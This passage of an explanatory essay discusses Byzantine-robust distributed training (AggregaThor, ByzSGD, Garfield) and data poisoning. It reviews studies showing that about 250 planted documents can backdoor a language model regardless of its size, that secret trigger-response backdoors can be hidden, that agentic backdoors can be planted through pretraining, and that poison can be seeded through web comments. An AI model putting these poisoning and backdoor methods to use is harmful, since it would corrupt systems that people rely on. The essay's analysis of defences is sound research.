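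El Mhamdi also says that robustness brings faster communication "for free". Most distributed training uses the TCP protocol, which resends lost packets of data and slows down when it detects losses, while UDP does neither. AggregaThor can use UDP and replace the missing data with random numbers because a robust rule can tolerate some nonsense values. When the network lost 10% of packets, AggregaThor reached 30% accuracy more than six times faster than TensorFlow with its usual protocol.

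However, the guarantee holds only if at most f workers use the unreliable connection, because the rule treats their damaged gradients the same way as malicious ones. In this test, eight workers used it, the most that MultiKrum could tolerate among 19, which left no allowance for workers that were actually malicious.

### When the server itself may lie

All these methods fail if an attacker controls the server, because the server can write anything into the model. El Mhamdi calls this the most important problem he is working on. His group developed ByzSGD to address it. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) presents ByzSGD as the first method that works without trusting any individual machine.

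ByzSGD uses several servers, each with its own copy of the model. It requires at least 3f + 2 servers to tolerate f Byzantine ones, and at least 3f + 1 workers to tolerate f Byzantine workers. The smallest system that can cope with one bad server and three bad workers therefore has five servers and ten workers. Each round of training then works as follows:

1. Every server sends its parameters to every worker. Each worker takes the first four sets to arrive, finds the median of each parameter, and computes a gradient for the resulting model.
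2. Every worker sends its gradient to every server. Each server takes the first seven, finds the four that lie closest together, and updates its copy with their average.
3. Every so often, the servers also exchange parameters, and each replaces its own with the median of the first four sets it receives.

The servers' copies drift apart between exchanges because each server may receive different gradients. Taking medians brings the copies closer again, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the honest copies eventually converge. The servers don't need to agree exactly on every update, which would require far more communication. The proof assumes that honest workers draw on the same kind of data and that honest servers can always reach one another eventually.

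The second step searches for the tightest group, a method El Mhamdi had earlier dismissed as too slow. It is practical here because seven gradients form only 35 groups of four. ByzSGD also handles slow phones differently from Kardam. It does not wait for them and uses only gradients from the current round, so a phone that is always late never contributes.

ByzSGD took about 32% longer than ordinary TensorFlow to converge. Its overhead per update ranged from 24% to 220%, depending on the setting. One reason for the overhead is that every worker sends its gradient to every server, so five servers put five times as many gradients on the network as one server would.

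Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020) examined this overhead more closely in *Garfield*, which presents a library of the same name that adds robust rules to TensorFlow and PyTorch. Communication accounted for more than 75% of the overhead, and the robust rules for only 11%. The overhead was 53% higher when the system tolerated bad servers as well as bad workers than when it tolerated bad workers alone. A faster aggregation rule would therefore reduce the overhead only slightly, while finding one server that everybody can trust would reduce it a great deal. Protection also reduced accuracy by up to 10% in large deployments, but protecting only against crashes did not.

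### Training over the open internet

Some recent projects have trained language models on strangers' computers, much as El Mhamdi imagined doing with phones, but they guard against bad contributions mainly by checking each one. In 2025, Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Outside contributors ran the model to generate attempted solutions to problems, and other machines used these for training. To catch cheats, verifiers recomputed a fingerprint of the model's internal activity and compared it with the one the contributor had sent. Rules like Krum, which combine gradients, did not apply because contributors did not submit any.

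Templar, a project that pays contributors through the Bittensor blockchain, does accept model updates from strangers. Its Gauntlet system, also from 2025, measures the model's error on sample data before and after applying a contributor's update, and rewards updates that reduce the error. Gauntlet is closer to Zeno++ than to Krum, Bulyan or Kardam because it tests whether an update helps instead of whether it resembles the others.

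## Poisoning through data, and whether a superintelligence could be poisoned

Outsiders can influence a model without joining the network that trains it. In the Future of Life Institute episode, El Mhamdi points out that a video platform learns from what its users do. When somebody likes or flags a video, the platform compares this with what its model predicted and computes a gradient from the difference. Each account therefore acts as a worker. A dishonest user can corrupt what the model learns by planting false or misleading examples in its training data, which is called data poisoning.

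His example is a video claiming that survivors of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were paid actors. Suppose a platform shows it to people searching for news of the survivors. Honest viewers dislike or flag it, and their gradients push the model away from recommending it. But a like produces a small gradient, while a follow-up video or an early comment that draws hundreds of replies produces a large one. If the platform averages the gradients, a few very active accounts can outweigh many quiet ones. Perry asks how 20 false gradients could spoil the average of 10,000 honest ones. They could if each were more than 500 times as large as an honest one.

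This is a thought experiment. When Perry asks how a platform weights its users, El Mhamdi replies "we don't know", and he later says academics can only speculate about what might go wrong on real platforms. His students were testing the idea on public datasets. He says a tiny fraction of dishonest users in those datasets could make a film recommender suggest a dangerous film to a depressed viewer. But a platform that capped each account's influence would be much harder to attack this way, and he offers no evidence that the large platforms lack such a cap.

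He made a bolder claim later that month in a Practical AI interview, *Staving off disaster through AI safety research*, saying that poisoned machine learning "already kills". He cited the World Health Organization's warning about vaccine hesitancy and a 30% rise in measles. But he also blamed platforms for maximising the time people spend watching. If shocking videos hold people's attention, a recommender will promote them even when every user is honest, and replacing the average with a median would not stop this. We therefore can't tell from the measles figures how much harm poisoning did.

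### When the honest majority is missing

Krum, Bulyan and Kardam all need an honest majority, and El Mhamdi calls this assumption "very optimistic" for the internet. He thinks it may be false for vaccines, because people who consider them safe seldom make videos saying so. The majority has to be among the people who produce data on a topic. If 10,000 users trust vaccines but only 30 of them post about it, 50 opponents who post are a majority. A better aggregation rule can't fix this, because Bareilles and colleagues prove that no such rule can be robust unless more than half of its inputs are honest.

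El Mhamdi proposes combining robust rules with measures of reputation, such as PageRank, which Google uses to rank web pages by the links they receive. A platform could identify the official accounts of hospitals and medical schools and give them more weight on medical topics. He calls this "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable, and compares it to the US Food and Drug Administration, which asks experts whether to approve a drug instead of holding a national vote.

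The proposal makes sense for factual questions that specialists have studied. It also makes fake accounts less useful, since a new account would carry little weight. But somebody has to choose the experts, and on a topic such as gun control people disagree about values as well as facts. Experts can also be wrong as a group. El Mhamdi and his co-authors note in a later paper that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual long listed homosexuality as a mental illness.

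Expert weighting still relies on a majority, measured by weight instead of by number of accounts. If ten institutions share all the weight equally, an attacker who takes over six of their accounts controls the result, whereas with 10,000 equally weighted accounts the attacker would need 5,001.

El Mhamdi and others later tried to collect more trustworthy data. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform of the same name, where volunteers compare videos two at a time and use a slider to show which should be widely recommended. Comparisons avoid a weakness of ordinary ratings, where a good mathematics video with strict reviewers can score lower than a poor video with lenient ones. Under a principle Hoang and colleagues call "one contributor, one unit force", each contributor pulls a video's overall score with the same limited force, so exaggerating gains little.

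This works only if each person has one account. Tournesol trusts email addresses from organisations where fake ones are hard to get, such as EPFL and the World Health Organization, and also lets members vouch for one another. Hoang and colleagues admit that the email rule excludes most potential contributors and can't guarantee that every account is genuine. Tournesol asks about expertise, but its equal-force principle is closer to one person, one vote than to epistocracy.

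El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, are more pessimistic. They argue that a large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure, for three reasons:

- Accurate models need more text than anybody can check. A billion people writing 300 words a day produce about 10^15 words in a decade, roughly a hundred times as many as all the world's books contain.
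- These models have enormous numbers of parameters and memorise much of what they read.
- Honest people disagree. Asked to name the greatest tennis player of all time, some will write Roger Federer and others Serena Williams, which makes it easier for a liar to pass as one more honest person with an unusual view.

Any robust estimate of the average gradient has a minimum error, which rises with the number of parameters and with disagreement among honest contributors. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that security will always reduce accuracy, and they call for a moratorium on rushed deployment.

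The limits on estimating an average are proven, but extending them to language models relies on the paper's claim that training a secure model is very unlikely to be easier than estimating an average securely. The theorems also apply to a learner that knows nothing about its contributors except what they send, but developers can check where a text came from or compare it with data they already trust, as Zeno++ does with gradients.

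### Is poisoning easier than defending?

In the episode, El Mhamdi said that computationally it is "way easier to be the poisoner". His evidence was an unfinished experiment in which a poisoner competed against a learner designed to resist it. Much of the later evidence supports him, but the attacks that worked best depended on certain conditions.

It was not obvious that false data could do as much damage as false gradients, because a Byzantine worker can send any vector, while a user can submit only data. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested data poisoning with images designed to produce harmful gradients. With plain SGD and averaging, and 1% of the images in each batch poisoned, three of four training runs collapsed.

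The attack did not ruin models trained with Adam, a common alternative to plain SGD that rescales each update. With a fifth of the images poisoned, the best accuracy fell from 67% to 61% at worst, although reaching it took 34 passes through the data instead of four. MultiKrum also helped overall, but 5% contamination could defeat a version set to tolerate 10%. The attacker in these tests knew the model's parameters and made new images at every step, which an ordinary user of a video platform could not do.

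Attackers of language models may need much less. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were not protected by being trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

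This is a serious problem for defences that rely on the malicious fraction being small. At 0.00016%, the poison is far below the share of Byzantine workers that Krum or Bulyan can tolerate. Yet the theorems behind these rules do not rule out a backdoor, because they only limit how far the overall update strays from the honest one, and a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase barely changes that update. All the documents that contain the phrase are false, so there is no honest majority among them to counter the attacker, as may also be the case for vaccine videos. By the same reasoning, being a tiny fraction of a platform's two billion accounts does not make 20 rogue accounts harmless.

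Searching the training data for the unwanted behaviour may not help either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), including El Mhamdi, made language models learn secret responses to secret prompts, neither of which appeared in the training data. They poisoned less than 0.005% of the text, and the models performed as well as before on standard tests. The paper also presents a benign use, in which the owner of a dataset could plant such a secret and later test whether somebody had trained a model on the data without permission.

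Defenders have some advantages too. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a language model into a safe assistant.

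An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning through strangers' comments on web pages, a route close to El Mhamdi's platform example. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. In simulations, 72% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed a developer's filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would need to try roughly 190,000 pages.

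Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting. Their estimate may be too high because they did not test websites' protections against bots, and it also depends on one developer's filters. Even if poisoning needs few documents, websites can make it harder by requiring people to log in before commenting and limiting how often they post. Developers can also remove comments before training.

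### Deadlines and plasma clouds

Perry ends by asking what this means for the future of AI. El Mhamdi says he has found two schools of thought at the conference, and that he has changed sides about three times in three months. Most people he spoke to took the first view, that a superintelligence, an AI more capable than people at every task, would by definition also be better at spotting poisoned data.

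El Mhamdi has settled on the view that a superintelligence could be poisoned. Any learner has limited time, so it must use observations and labels that it has not fully checked, and a malicious agent can plant false ones. He is talking about a superintelligence that may or may not share human goals, and he takes it as obvious that one properly aligned with those goals would resist poisoning.

To illustrate, he describes a thought experiment he had put to Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. A superintelligence from Earth travels to a planet where intelligent life has emerged from electrical signals between clouds of plasma. The clouds know it is coming and agree to act stupid while it studies them. The superintelligence collects its data, goes home and reports that the planet contains only passive plasma.

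Perry objects that a superintelligence would expect this kind of trick, since two people on a podcast have just thought of it. El Mhamdi accepts that this is the natural rebuttal, but asks how much time the superintelligence has to draw its conclusions. Perry adds that it may lack the computing power to model other agents well enough to tell whether they are lying.

The reply is reasonable, but the main difficulty in this example is the lack of an honest majority rather than the lack of time, since every cloud is in on the plot. If the clouds deceive the visitor perfectly, analysing the same observations for longer will not reveal the truth. The visitor needs evidence the clouds don't control, such as a measurement they did not anticipate. A deadline matters because it limits the search for such evidence. Expecting deceit would still help, since the visitor could report that it doesn't know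 whether the clouds are intelligent instead of reaching a false conclusion.

The two schools also disagree less than they seem to. A superintelligence could be better than any human at detecting false data and still miss some of it. El Mhamdi argues convincingly that immunity is not guaranteed, but it does not follow that poisoning a superintelligence would be easy or likely. The clouds all have to perform flawlessly for the whole visit, and a learner with a deadline can still focus its checking on the claims that matter most. Perry makes the related point that a superintelligence with very few enemies could do without protection.

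Some evidence suggests that highly capable AI systems can still have serious weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The attackers trained an opponent using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games. The attack exploited KataGo after it had been trained and did not poison its training data, so it supports El Mhamdi only by analogy. KataGo is also a narrow system, and FAR.AI acknowledges that more general systems might be more robust. It estimated a 35% chance that nobody would ever solve the wider problem of AI systems being exploitable.

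### Are larger models harder to poison?

Recent experiments have found that larger models are easier to backdoor than smaller ones, the opposite of what we would expect if ability brought resistance to poisoning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of three sizes on the same amount of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then trained them further on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer as agents. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. The success rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. A second type of trigger worked much less often, but its success rate also rose with size, from 2.1% to 10.5%.

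*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a similar trend in models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The experimenters tried to change the models' attitudes towards 30 public figures with poisoned data, and they succeeded for more of these figures in the largest model than in either of the other two.

Graf and colleagues found a different pattern when they planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, initial training shifted preferences by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model (65 million parameters) and the largest (1.3 billion). After further training on clean conversations, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of the shift and the largest only 2.6. One possible explanation is that ordinary conversations train a model to answer everyday questions, which weakens a planted opinion, but seldom contain the trigger for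 a backdoor.

Poisoning can also make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly C × ε^a, and both C and a were higher for larger models. A higher C increases the damage, but because ε is less than 1, a higher a reduces it, especially when ε is very small. Poisoning might therefore damage a larger model more than a smaller one when much of the data is corrupt, but less when only a little is.
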